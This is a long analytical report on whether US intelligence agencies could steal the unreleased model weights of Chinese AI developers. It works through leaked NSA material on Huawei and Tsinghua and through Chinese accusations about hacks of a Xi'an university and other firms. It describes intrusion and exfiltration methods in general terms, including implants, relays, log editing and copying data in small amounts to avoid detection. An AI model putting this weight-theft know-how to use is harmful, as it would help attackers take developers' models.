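# Could US Intelligence Steal the Model Weights of Chinese AI Developers?

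## What would have to be stolen, and who would steal it

Companies in the United States and China spend billions of dollars training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Training produces files containing the model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted until the model can write, program and reason. Some of the largest models have a trillion or more weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

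That makes weights an obvious target for theft. American researchers and officials have worried for years that Chinese spies will steal them from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Far fewer people have asked about American spies stealing Chinese weights, although China has several developers of highly capable models and the United States has agencies whose job includes breaking into foreign computer networks.

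Eight Chinese developers matter most here. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, belongs to the hedge fund High-Flyer. Alibaba, ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Tencent (which runs WeChat) are large internet companies with AI divisions. Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun are younger firms whose main business is their models. A US government advisory of September 2026 about the copying of American models names all eight except ByteDance and Tencent, according to *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026).

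Chinese AI developers publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so the models worth stealing are the ones they keep private. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece about American companies, makes this argument about "internal models", meaning future releases still in testing and specialized systems that help with AI research. The same reasoning applies equally well to Chinese companies.

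### What a developer has that a spy might want

Weights are only one of a developer's secrets. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, treats weights, code, training data and documentation as things a developer can release separately. A thief can also steal them separately, and each has different uses.

Source code is the set of programs a developer uses to train a model, test it and serve it to users. Training data is the material the model learned from. Neither is a working model. A skilled team with both, a large number of chips and several months might train something similar, but it still wouldn't have the original model.

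Research methods are harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organization RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may be a new model architecture, a way of cleaning data, or a trick for running a finished model faster. It can take up tens of thousands of lines of code or a couple of sentences, and it can be in a design document, a chat thread and a researcher's head at once. The experts RAND consulted thought that some of the field's most important ideas could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

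Stolen weights and stolen methods also benefit a thief in different ways. A thief can use stolen weights at once, either running the model or training it further for some special purpose, without doing any research. A stolen method doesn't provide a model, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it to give better ones. A rival who had learned the core of this technique before publication would have gained an advantage that compounded with each new generation of models. A method is of little use, however, without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The two categories overlap a bit, since close study of weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

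Internal messages cover everything above, along with release plans, test results, chip supplies and who has access to which machine.

### Three grades of access

When a news story says that spies "hacked" a company, it could mean almost anything from reading one employee's email to walking off with the firm's most valuable product. The evidence about American spying on Chinese technology companies is easier to judge with three grades of access in mind:

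1. **Communications.** The intruder reads the developer's email, chat or calls.
2. **Documents and code.** The intruder copies design papers, research notes and source code.
3. **Weights.** The intruder copies the full weights of an unreleased model.

Evidence that US intelligence can steal one grade of material does not prove that it can steal the next. The best-known American operation against a Chinese technology company, the NSA's penetration of the telecommunications maker Huawei, involved email and source code, not model weights.

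The grades differ partly because companies protect some assets better than others. The RAND framework has five levels of security for weights and five for insights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second. Getting past the weaker defenses would show very little about whether an intruder could get past the stronger ones. Another reason is size. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, roughly a hundred million times as much as a ten-kilobyte email. Some ways of slipping an email out of a network unnoticed will not work for a terabyte.

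American developers' own losses show the grades of theft occurring separately. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI, and in 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. The Cipher Brief piece on unreleased models mentions both cases but no loss of weights in either. However, an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), noted that the weights of at least one leading model of its day, and perhaps a second, had already leaked irretrievably.

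Success at the lower grades can still improve the odds of reaching the highest. An administrator's messages may contain passwords, a map of the network, or the name of the server that holds the latest model. How much these help depends on the developer's defenses, about which outsiders know little. A thief can also skip the lower grades, since an employee with the right permissions could copy the weights without anyone having read an email.

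### Who would do it

The main candidate is the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence from the communications and electronic systems that foreign targets use. According to NSA's *Signals Intelligence (SIGINT) Overview*, the agency may gather information only about international terrorists and foreign powers, organizations or persons, and it acts on formal requests from other parts of the government. Its authority comes from Executive Order 12333, the presidential order that sets the ground rules for US intelligence. The order limits what the agency may collect about "US persons", which include companies incorporated in the United States but not those incorporated in Hangzhou or Beijing.

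Signals intelligence once meant mostly intercepting communications, which can still capture a developer's calls and emails as they cross a network. Model weights mostly stay on servers in a data center, so an agency would normally have to hack into those servers to get them. Intelligence agencies call this computer network exploitation. NSA's *Computer Network Exploitation (CNE) Classification Guide* (2010), a leaked top-secret document that the German magazine *Der Spiegel* published in 2015, defines it as gathering data from the computer systems or networks of a target or adversary, together with the operations that make such gathering possible. Disrupting or destroying data and machines is a separate activity, called computer network attack. The guide came from Tailored Access Operations (TAO), which was then the name of the NSA's hacking unit and is still the name Chinese accusers use.

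The guide defines two broad ways to get into a target's machines. Remote subversion needs no physical access to them, while physical subversion does and includes planting hardware implants and tampering with equipment in the target's supply chain before delivery. Staff in the field may carry out covert work to support either. A developer that disconnected its most valuable servers from the internet would therefore still have to guard against physical subversion.

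US Cyber Command, the military command for operations in cyberspace, is headquartered alongside the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. It can disrupt an adversary's networks as well as defend American ones. The two organizations' work overlaps, and the NSA does not keep secret that its network exploitation supports US attack operations. But copying weights damages nothing, so the job falls more naturally to the NSA.

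The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency are chiefly responsible for spying through people, according to NSA's archived web page *Signals Intelligence Menu*. The CIA has been recruiting in China rather publicly. *CIA Boosts Social Media Campaign to Recruit Chinese Officials* (2025) reports that an agency official hopes a series of online videos will bring in secrets about technology, among other subjects. A later video was aimed at Chinese military officers, and CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers* notes that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has described China as its top intelligence priority.

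It is unclear how well any of this works. *The New York Times* reported in 2017 that Beijing had broken up the CIA's spying operations in China over several years. Still, a human source could be very useful for stealing AI secrets in particular. The 20 experts who advised the RAND team rated human spying as highly feasible for attackers at every skill level, at least when the target was know-how.

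### Has it happened, could it happen, would Washington want it?

Whether an agency can steal something, whether it has, and whether it wants to are three separate questions, and people who argue about state hacking tend to confuse them. An agency may be able to steal something it has never stolen, or badly want something it can't get.

English-language news and web searches turn up no report that US or allied intelligence has stolen the weights of a Chinese developer's model. Chinese-language sources may contain claims that the English-language press has not reported.

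Chinese officials have had good occasions to accuse Americans of stealing Chinese models. In September 2026, a US advisory accused Chinese firms of "distilling" American models, that is, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. China's foreign ministry called on Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", but *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports no countercharge that Americans steal Chinese models. A week later, Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence and counterintelligence ministry, published an article that listed six major AI risks and cited espionage and data leaks as significant concerns. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of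 a leap in hacking ability. It reports no allegation by Chen that anyone had used them against China, and it mentions no stolen weights. His ministry's warning of June 2026, covered in The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026), was about Chinese users leaking data through middlemen who sell access to foreign models.

This silence is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Beijing readily publicizes American hacking in other fields, but officials would also say nothing if they had missed a theft or found it too embarrassing to admit.

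When DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models surprised much of the world in early 2025, senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised too. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, another opinion piece, infers that the intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research on the company. If so, they were probably not deep inside its network at the time. The piece acknowledges that it is hard to establish what the agencies knew, since so much of their work is secret. A lapse in 2024 would also be weak evidence about 2026.

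To judge whether US intelligence could steal the weights, we need to weigh the agencies' record against other well-defended networks, the Chinese developers' security, and how hard it would be to move a very large file without anyone noticing. Evidence about targets unrelated to AI can help, as long as the three grades are kept separate.

**Would Washington want it?** The CIA was already worrying about Soviet work on "artificial-intelligence" in 1964, according to Mulligan's *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the agency's own journal. The most direct recent statement came from the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, on September 8, 2026, the same day as the distillation advisory. Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) reports his view that information held by Chinese companies in AI, semiconductors and biotechnology can count as intelligence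 for the CIA. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper and the article is a polemic, so its paraphrase deserves some caution, though it also reports that *The New York Times* called the remarks "rare".

Even at face value, the remark is about information. An agency may want to know how good a company's next model is, which chips trained it and whether the Chinese military will use it. The agency could learn most of that from communications and documents, and the weights might add only a little.

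### Why the evidence is indirect

A document that settles the matter probably won't be public for decades. Under the NSA's 2010 classification guide, the fact that the agency breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence is unclassified, but the fact that it targets a particular country is at least secret. The identity of a target network is top secret, as is the fact that the agency has tried, successfully or not, to exploit a specific flaw at a specific organization. The standard term is 25 years from the document's creation or the original decision to classify, whichever is later. If similar rules still apply, documents about a 2026 theft would stay classified until at least 2051, and officials could withhold them even then.

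The victim could also disclose the theft, but may not know about it. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a careful intruder will try to make the transfer look like ordinary traffic or erase the logs that recorded it. A developer that did find out would have to decide whether to tell its customers, its investors and the Chinese authorities, and the authorities would have their own reasons to publicize the discovery or keep it secret. What the public learns about American intrusions has usually come instead from a leak inside an American agency, an accusation that suits Beijing's purposes, or a security firm's analysis of tools that the intruders left behind.

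## Leaked NSA documents on Huawei and other Chinese networks

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many of the agency's classified documents and gave them to journalists. Much of what outsiders know about American hacking in China still comes from that leak. The most detailed case it revealed involves Huawei, the Shenzhen company whose routers and switches carry phone and internet traffic in much of the world.

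The NSA's hacking of Huawei is the closest precedent in the leaked documents for a theft of model weights. Huawei was a private Chinese technology company with files it badly wanted to protect, and the NSA gained access to some of them. Huawei's secrets at the time were about network equipment, and there were no large language models to steal.

### The break-in at Huawei

In March 2014, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* revealed an NSA operation against Huawei, code-named Shotgiant. The *Times* article, *N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014), reported that the agency had got into servers at Huawei's sealed headquarters in Shenzhen, collected information on how the company's large routers and switches worked, and monitored the communications of top executives.

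Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) reports that NSA hackers copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal documents for training engineers on Huawei products, and got into the company's email archive. According to a top-secret NSA presentation, they also gained access to the secret source code of individual products. The magazine doesn't name the products or specify how much code was accessed.

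The NSA could easily collect Huawei's email in bulk because the company sent all of its employees' messages through one office in Shenzhen, where the agency had penetrated the network. From January 2009 the agency could read a large share of the company's mail, including messages from Ren Zhengfei, the chief executive, and Sun Yafang, the chairwoman. An NSA employee wrote of having "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

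Sanger and Perlroth also describe a document in which analysts worried that they were missing many of Ren's communications. Both this and the earlier remark could be true, because an intruder can have far more email than anyone could read and still lack the most important messages. Similarly, someone could copy half of an AI developer's files without finding the latest model.

The two publications date the operation differently. The *Times* reported that the covert program began in 2007 and that the NSA's hacking unit, TAO, had found a way into Huawei's headquarters by 2010. *Der Spiegel* reported that the operation began at the start of 2009. Both accounts could be right if the agency started work on Huawei in 2007, reached the email in January 2009 and wrote up the results in 2010. This is a guess, but it would mean the NSA needed about two years to get inside.

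### What the NSA wanted from Huawei

One purpose of Shotgiant was to find out whether Huawei was a front for China's People's Liberation Army, as American officials suspected. Another was to learn how to break into Huawei's products. Huawei sold equipment to countries that avoided buying American, so if the NSA could exploit that equipment, it could spy on the customers' phone and computer networks. Sanger and Perlroth list Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba as priority targets. The NSA could also use the same access for offensive operations if the president ordered them.

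John Bumgarner of the US Cyber Consequences Unit, a non-profit research institute, told the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that NSA analysts would have searched the source code for back doors planted by Huawei and for zero-days, flaws unknown to the manufacturer that the NSA could then use itself. According to a leaked NSA catalogue, the agency already had hidden software for Huawei routers and firewalls, some of it available as early as 2008. NSA operators installed it in the code that a device runs when it first powers up.

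So the NSA probably wanted the code mainly to help it break into other people's networks, rather than to build routers. An agency that stole a model's weights might want to run the model itself, and Shotgiant provides no evidence that the NSA had that kind of motive.

NSA's *Huawei Powerpoint Slides*, a pair of leaked slides from 2010, includes a plan that bears more directly on AI. The agency intended to record the methods used on Huawei so that it could later target other "non-partnerable" companies, presumably meaning companies that would never agree to cooperate with it. A Chinese AI developer would fit that description well.

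The other item is a list of intelligence gaps, things the NSA wanted to know and didn't. It includes undersea fiber, the supply chain, and Huawei's research and development facilities. Companies keep unreleased products in such facilities. In 2010, the NSA had been reading Huawei's email for about a year but still did not think it knew enough about the company's research. It may have filled this gap later, or the gap may have concerned something as basic as where the buildings were.

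### What is missing from the Huawei documents

The published documents do not settle whether Huawei was working for the Chinese military. NSA staff also worried that China could use Huawei's equipment around the world to collect signals intelligence, but *Der Spiegel* found nothing in the documents showing whether the agency had confirmed this concern.

The reporting also leaves out how the NSA got in. Sanger and Perlroth withheld technical details at the request of the Obama administration, which cited national security. A stolen password, a flaw in a mail server and a bribed technician would each have different implications for an AI developer today, and the public can't tell which of them, if any, the NSA used. The request is some evidence that the operation took place, since officials would otherwise have little reason to ask a newspaper to withhold its technical details.

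William Plummer, a senior Huawei executive in the United States, told the *Times* that the company had no idea it was an NSA target. Companies don't always tell the truth about breaches, and Plummer may not have heard what security staff in Shenzhen knew. But if he was right, hackers read the email of one of the world's largest makers of network equipment for a year or more, and the company learned of it from journalists.

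It is also unclear when the operation ended. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Snowden's disclosures had put a stop to it.

On September 20, 2023, nine years after the press reports, China's Ministry of State Security accused TAO of invading servers at Huawei's headquarters in 2009 and monitoring them continuously. The ministry made the accusation in a WeChat post, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2023). Bloomberg's *China Accuses US of Hacking Huawei Servers as Far Back as 2009* (2023) noted that the ministry gave no details of attacks after 2009. The post makes the main claim an official Chinese government position, but it is weak independent confirmation because the ministry could have taken everything it wrote about Huawei from *Der Spiegel*.

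### Phone companies, cables and a university

Snowden had made his first disclosures about China in June 2013, while staying in Hong Kong. MCLC's *Snowden's exit from HK* quotes him as telling the *South China Morning Post*, a local newspaper, that he had taken a job with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton because the job would let him see which computers the NSA had broken into around the world. He also showed the newspaper records that, according to its article *Snowden reveals more US cyberspying details*, listed the IP addresses (numbers that identify machines on a network) of specific computers, the dates of attacks, and whether the NSA was still monitoring each machine.

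Snowden's best-supported claim from June was that the NSA had hacked major Chinese mobile phone companies and taken millions of private text messages. Sanger and Perlroth later reported that, according to a leaked document from April 2013, the agency had cracked two of China's biggest mobile networks and could track important military units through them.

He also named Pacnet, which owned more than 46,000 kilometers of undersea cable and connected 16 data centers across Asia. According to Lam's *US hacked Pacnet, Asia Pacific fibre-optic network operator, in 2009*, the NSA attacked computers at Pacnet's Hong Kong headquarters that year and had since ended the operation. A cable operator is useful to spies mostly for the traffic it carries, and access to its office computers would not by itself give them access to its customers' servers.

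The third target, Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the most interesting for AI because it is one of China's leading research institutions. It also hosts the China Education and Research Network, one of the country's six main internet backbones. The records showed the NSA hacking at least 63 computers and servers at Tsinghua on a single day in January 2013 (Lam, *NSA targeted China's Tsinghua University in extensive hacking attacks, says Snowden*).

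Snowden argued that the records proved hacking because some of the addresses in them were internal, usable only inside the university's own network. He said nobody could have learned these addresses without hacking the machines or having physical access to them. That is a little too strong, because internal addresses sometimes leak, for example in email headers. A dated list of dozens of machines would be harder to explain that way.

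An unnamed official at Tsinghua told a party-backed newspaper that the reports were inaccurate. Luo Ping, a professor of internet security there, did not comment on Snowden's specific claims, but said in a Reuters story carried by VOA that people in the field had known "very early on" that the NSA was inside China's backbone networks. Luo had warned about American attacks in research papers five or six years earlier, and thought the defenses were still relatively weak.

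None of this shows what the NSA took from Tsinghua, if anything. The agency may have wanted the backbone traffic and had no interest in the laboratories. Breaking into 63 machines on a large campus is also much easier than breaking into one particular server that a company has worked hard to protect.

The main weakness of the records is that they "cannot be independently verified", as the newspaper itself acknowledged in Lam's *Classified US data shows Hong Kong hacking targets*. Duns's *Chinese Whispers* quotes at greater length from the same report, which put the success rate of attacks on Hong Kong computers above 75 percent. The sample was small and included only civilian computers. The coverage doesn't explain how the NSA chose its targets or what it counted as a success, so the figure can't be used to estimate the odds of success against a well-defended company.

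### How large the hacking effort was

In August 2013 *The Washington Post* reported on the secret US intelligence budget, which Snowden had also leaked. According to the full story, syndicated in the Daily Herald as *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops*, the US carried out 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011. Nearly three-quarters were against top-priority targets, which former officials said included China.

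The number says little about theft, because it counts operations to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data and machines, not operations to copy files.

Most of the spying took place under a program called GENIE, which cost $652 million. Its operators broke into foreign networks and left implants, hidden software that let them return and control the machines. The budget projected at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, up from 21,252 in 2008. TAO built them to survive software and equipment upgrades, copy stored data and tunnel into connected networks. The operators also altered system logs to hide their activity. Stealing weights would require much the same abilities.

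However, in 2011 GENIE made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines in which it had active implants, about one in eight, even with a staff of 1,870. The NSA was short of people to run its break-ins, and it had begun using an automated system called TURBINE that could manage "potentially millions of implants". NSA staff would presumably have given a high-priority company their attention, as they did with Huawei. From other targets, the agency was collecting far less than the number of implants suggests.

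The budget also ranked China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as the four hardest countries to penetrate. Chinese networks were already hard to penetrate in 2013, but the NSA had got into several of them.

In *Inside the NSA's ultra-secret China hacking group*, Matthew Aid (2013), a historian of the NSA, wrote that TAO had been successfully penetrating Chinese computer and telecommunications systems for almost 15 years. The NSA created TAO in 1997, so the unit must have turned to China almost immediately. According to Aid, some 600 operators worked in shifts around the clock, and the unit's work produced some of the best intelligence available on China. Aid relied on confidential sources, including former NSA officials, who may have been inclined to speak well of their old colleagues. His general account fits the leaked documents, but his claim about the quality of the intelligence is impossible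 to check.

Besides hacking remotely, the NSA ran a program for covert field work called TAREX. A leaked guide to the program, published in The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), listed Beijing as one of three foreign sites with a "forward-based" presence. The same set of documents suggested that clandestine field agents might tamper with a target's equipment before delivery, which is a concern for an AI developer that buys thousands of servers.

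Another document in the set, dated 2004, briefly mentioned NSA agents under cover in "commercial entities". Schneier (2014), a security expert, pointed out in *NSA Has Undercover Operatives in Foreign Companies* that there were no specifics, and that it was hard to tell whether the operatives worked at foreign companies or only visited them as contractors. He saw no reason to think that the NSA had since changed its practices.

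The NSA also took data that Chinese hackers were stealing from others. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* quotes a January 2015 *Der Spiegel* report about a hacking campaign that the agency traced to China. The NSA then read internal United Nations data as the hackers collected it. According to a 2011 report, the agency could "tap into Chinese SIGINT collection".

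This was impressive, because professional hackers ought to be careful about their own security. But it may have been easier than it sounds, since hackers often work through machines outside their own protected networks, and the command center in this case was an address somewhere in Asia. If a third country's spies stole Chinese weights, the NSA might also be able to use this method to copy the weights from them.

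### How far to trust the leaks

Leaked documents have an advantage over public accusations because they weren't written for the public. The NSA employee who complained about having too much data from Huawei had no reason to intimidate Beijing or impress the public. When *Der Spiegel* asked about Huawei, US government spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden declined to discuss specific operations and did not call the documents false.

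However, NSA employees write to impress their bosses. A presentation about a big operation is likely to focus on what went well, and a budget request has to persuade someone to fund it. The public has also seen only the documents that Snowden took and journalists chose to publish. If the NSA tried and failed to get into ten other Chinese technology companies, its presentations might never have mentioned those failures.

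The material also varies a good deal in quality, even though it all appeared within a year and agrees in outline. The Huawei slides are public, and two news organizations examined documents about the operation. The Tsinghua claim rests on records that one newspaper saw and on Snowden's explanation of them. Aid's history relies on unnamed sources.

### From source code to model weights

Shotgiant gave the NSA the lower two grades of access, which cover communications and then documents and code. Huawei had 150,000 employees and built networks, so it should have been better than most companies at defending its own. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are much smaller and have no comparable history in network equipment. If the NSA targeted either company with similar effort and skill, it would very likely get the company's email and would probably get some of its code.

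The NSA's theft of Huawei's source code is relevant to model weights because weights are as valuable to an AI developer as source code was to Huawei. *Der Spiegel* called source code "the holy grail of computer companies", which was about right for a company like Huawei. The operation shows that a Chinese company's strong desire to keep a file secret was not enough to stop the NSA from getting it.

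But companies can protect model weights more tightly than source code. Engineers have to read and change source code every day, so copies tend to end up on many machines, including some used for email. Far fewer people need their own copy of a finished model's weights, so a careful developer can keep the full set on a few servers. Weights are also far larger than code, which makes them harder to move out unnoticed.

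The NSA reached the code of "individual" products. These may all have been products that Huawei was already selling, since those would have been the most useful for spying on its customers. The nearest equivalent to an unreleased model would be designs still in Huawei's laboratories, and the only evidence about those is the slide that listed the research facilities as a gap.

The documents are also old. The most recent are from 2013, and most of the Huawei material is from around 2010. Both attackers and defenders have better tools now, and we can't tell from the leak which side has gained more.

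The leaks gave Chinese companies a reason to improve their security. Pacnet began a security audit across its operations within weeks, according to Perez in *Pacnet launches security probe after Edward Snowden Hong Kong hacking claims*. China started a review of the foreign-made telecommunications equipment in its networks, iTnews reported in *NSA hacked Pacnet, Chinese telcos*. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun were all founded after 2013, in a country where anyone interested in security could read about what the NSA had done to Huawei.

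Awareness of the threat did not necessarily prevent attacks. Luo had been publishing warnings for years before the NSA reportedly attacked Tsinghua in January 2013. Switching to Chinese equipment may also have had drawbacks. A network that replaced its American routers with Huawei ones in 2013 was moving to a manufacturer whose code the NSA had already studied, although code from 2010 would be of limited use against today's data center equipment.

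Finally, Huawei was an unusually high priority for the NSA. Shotgiant involved the White House intelligence coordinator and the FBI, and *Der Spiegel* quotes a document describing the threat from the company as "unique". There is no public sign that any AI developer was a comparable priority before DeepSeek's models surprised Washington in early 2025. If the agency started on a developer then and moved as fast as it seems to have with Huawei, it would get into the company's email around the beginning of 2027. This estimate is weak because it rests on one operation. Developers also release several models in two years, so an intruder who arrived too late to steal one could wait inside the network for the next.

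## Chinese government accusations against the NSA and CIA

The Snowden documents end in 2013. For the years since, the most detailed public claims about American hacking in China come from the Chinese government and the security companies that work with it. Three official bodies make most of the accusations. The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC) and the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT) publish technical reports, and the Ministry of State Security makes announcements.

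If the accusations are true, American hackers were still breaking into Chinese companies and copying their source code more than a decade after the NSA did it to Huawei. But the accusers have political reasons to make these claims, and they publish little evidence that outsiders can check.

### The university in Xi'an

The best-documented case involves Northwestern Polytechnical University. According to Hong Kong Free Press, the university specializes in aeronautical and space research and is funded by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has links to military research, and in 2001 Washington put it on a list of entities that act against US security interests, according to Times Higher Education. US intelligence would therefore have had an ordinary reason to spy on it.

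On June 22, 2022, the university announced that foreign hackers had sent its staff and students phishing emails containing Trojans, programs that look harmless but let an intruder in. Police in Xi'an said the next day that they had opened a case, and they blamed hackers and criminals abroad without naming a country, according to Yuan's article *证据确凿!网络攻击西北工业大学的是美国国家安全局* in the Chinese edition of Global Times.

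On September 5, CVERC and the security company Qihoo 360 blamed the United States. In their first report, which the news site Kankanews reprinted in full, they accused TAO, the NSA's hacking unit, of using 41 of the agency's own tools against the university. They said the hackers had worked through 54 relay machines and proxy servers in 17 countries. A relay passes on commands, so the victim sees an address in Japan or South Korea instead of the United States. The investigators also said they had evidence against 13 people who had attacked China directly from the United States, but did not name them.

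The total of 41 tools seems to count variants of the same program separately, since CVERC described only about a dozen tools by name and mentioned 14 versions of one backdoor and 12 of another.

According to CVERC, the hackers took passwords, configurations of the university's key network equipment, and data for managing and maintaining the network. CVERC called this "core technical data", but the list includes no aerospace research. An intruder can use such files to move around a network. The hackers may have taken them to reach the research, or they may have wanted the network itself.

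CVERC accused TAO of stealing 140 gigabytes of data from targets across China "in recent years", and gave no figure for the university alone. News reports often don't make this clear, though Times Higher Education does. An AFP story in Hong Kong Free Press describes TAO as infiltrating the university's networks and taking control of "tens of thousands of network devices", but that number also refers to the whole country.

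For a whole country over several years, 140 gigabytes is not much data. A trillion-weight model fills a terabyte, about seven times as much. CVERC may have counted only the thefts it could document, so the real total could be much higher.

CVERC's first report gives no date for the break-in, but it names Robert Joyce as the head of TAO at the time and gives his term as 2013 to 2017. At least part of the theft therefore happened about five years or more before CVERC announced it. The phishing emails of 2022 may have led investigators to a much older intrusion.

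Some of what CVERC claimed to know could hardly have come from the university's computers. It said it had evidence of more than 60 contracts that the NSA had signed with American telecommunications operators through cover companies, but its report reproduces none of them. It also gave the operation's internal code name as "shotXXXX", with the end masked, which starts the same way as Shotgiant, the operation against Huawei. Chinese investigators might have got this information from a spy, by hacking an American contractor, or from leaked documents that the public hasn't seen, or they might have made it up.

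### How the investigators got from Xi'an to the NSA

CVERC explained its reasoning in a second report on September 27, 2022. In February 2025, *An inside look at NSA (Equation Group) TTPs from China’s lense* (inversecos, 2025) reconstructed the investigation from Chinese-language reports by CVERC and two companies, Qihoo 360 and Pangu Lab. Lina Lau, a security researcher in Australia who blogs as inversecos, was interested in the methods and said that no independent source had verified the claims.

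In this reconstruction, the hackers first used two zero-days in SunOS, an old operating system for servers, to take over machines at universities and companies in countries near China. From there they broke into the target university's outward-facing servers and installed a program called SECONDDATE on the routers at the edge of its network. When someone on campus visited a popular website, SECONDDATE could redirect the browser to FOXACID, an NSA system known from the Snowden leaks, which would attack the browser and take over the computer. Another tool recorded administrators' passwords as they logged in to other machines. The hackers compressed and encrypted the data they wanted, sent it out through the relays and edited the logs. Lau partly inferred the order of the middle steps.

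Lau's blog post makes two claims that are not in CVERC's first report. It describes the theft of "classified research data", which is not on CVERC's list, and it links four American internet addresses to the NSA's cover companies. According to CVERC, those four addresses belonged to American telecommunications operators, and the cover companies had bought other addresses in Egypt, the Netherlands and Colombia.

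The investigators' first clue was that 98 percent of the attacks took place between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. in Beijing, which is 9 a.m. to 4 p.m. on the US East Coast in summer. They found no attacks on American weekends, Memorial Day or Independence Day, and none over Christmas. The newsletter Pekingnology translated much of the second report in *How Beijing determines US hacked Chinese university, INFRASTRUCTURE, & ~80 countries*. If the figures are right, the hackers almost certainly worked to an American schedule. A group trying to frame the United States could also keep American hours, but it would have to do so for a long time. CVERC did not publish the logs, so nobody else can check the pattern.

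The hackers also used American English, English-language software and a US keyboard, but this is much weaker evidence. Programmers all over the world do the same, and most keyboards sold in China use the US layout.

One hacker, working through a relay in South Korea, also failed to change a setting before running a script, and the resulting error message revealed a directory on the hacker's own machine called "autoutils". CVERC identified this as the name of TAO's tool directory but did not explain how it knew. It most likely learned the name from the NSA hacking tools that an anonymous group, the Shadow Brokers, began publishing in 2016. If so, anyone running the leaked tools might have produced the same message.

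In Pekingnology's translation, this mistake happened at 5:36 p.m. in Beijing, or 5:36 a.m. in Washington. That is outside the hours that supposedly cover 98 percent of the attacks, and so is 5:36 a.m. in Beijing, in case the translator mixed up morning and afternoon. A single exception doesn't contradict the pattern, but it is a little strange that the session CVERC described most closely was one.

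The strongest clue is the 41 tools. Sixteen were identical to tools the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and another 23 were 97 percent similar but configured differently. The last two had no match in the leak, but CVERC said they needed other TAO tools to work. These findings are good evidence that the NSA wrote the software, but weaker evidence that the NSA was using it in Xi'an, because anyone could download the leaked tools. Some researchers doubted the accusation for this reason, according to *Targeting of Northwestern Polytechnical University* (2022), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of state-sponsored hacks.

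CVERC answered this objection by saying that some of the tools were on Chinese machines before the Shadow Brokers published them. If that is true, very few people outside the NSA could have put them there. This is the most important claim in the investigation, but as Lau points out, the investigators gave no further information about it.

They also published little else that others could test. CVERC masked the last number in each of the four American IP addresses, leaving 256 possibilities for each. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that the first report contained no meaningful "indicators of compromise", the technical traces that let other companies look for the same hackers on their own networks. Lau's list does include digital fingerprints of a SECONDDATE file, which a security company could use to find copies elsewhere, but finding one would not show who had installed the file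 at the university.

The NSA probably did break into Northwestern Polytechnical University. The university is a plausible target for an agency that had already broken into Tsinghua. The attackers' working hours and tools also suggest the NSA, and no other obvious suspect would take American holidays off. This judgment depends heavily on whether CVERC described its evidence honestly.

### Eight more cases

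In July 2023 Global Times published a claim by the chief executive of Antiy, a Chinese security company, that the United States had hacked sensors belonging to the Wuhan Earthquake Monitoring Center. The newspaper cited a report by CVERC and Qihoo 360. The American security company SentinelOne looked for that report but found it on neither organization's website. SentinelOne's *China’s Cyber Revenge* (2024) describes the accusation as entirely unsubstantiated.

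CNCERT's accusations are more detailed. It announced two cases in December 2024 and published a report on each the following month. One victim, an unnamed company in "smart energy" and digital information, is the closest to an AI developer of any victim in the official accusations. CNCERT's report on the case, reproduced in Huanqiu's *美网络攻击我国某智慧能源和数字信息大型高科技企业事件调查报告* (2025), describes how hackers used two flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, to take over the company's mail server in 2023. They then took control of more than 30 other machines, including the server that held the company's source code and the computers of three network administrators. On May 2, 2023, they copied files with titles such as "network topology".

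When these hackers exported executives' email, they copied some mailboxes whole but took only messages from certain dates from the fullest ones. CNCERT thought they did this to lower the risk of detection. If they worried about copying a large mailbox, the weights of a large model would be much harder to take undetected.

Global Times' *Two investigative reports show recent cyberattacks on Chinese tech firms* (2025) gives 1.03 gigabytes as the total project data stolen from this company, but the Chinese text gives that figure only as an example from July 26, 2023.

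The other victim was an institute for advanced materials. CGTN's *China releases report on U.S. cyberattacks targeting a tech enterprise* (2025) describes how hackers took over the update function of the institute's document system and used it to send Trojans to 276 computers. The Trojans searched for files containing keywords related to the institute's work and sent back the matches. The hackers used a different set of keywords each time, so they must have known roughly what they were looking for.

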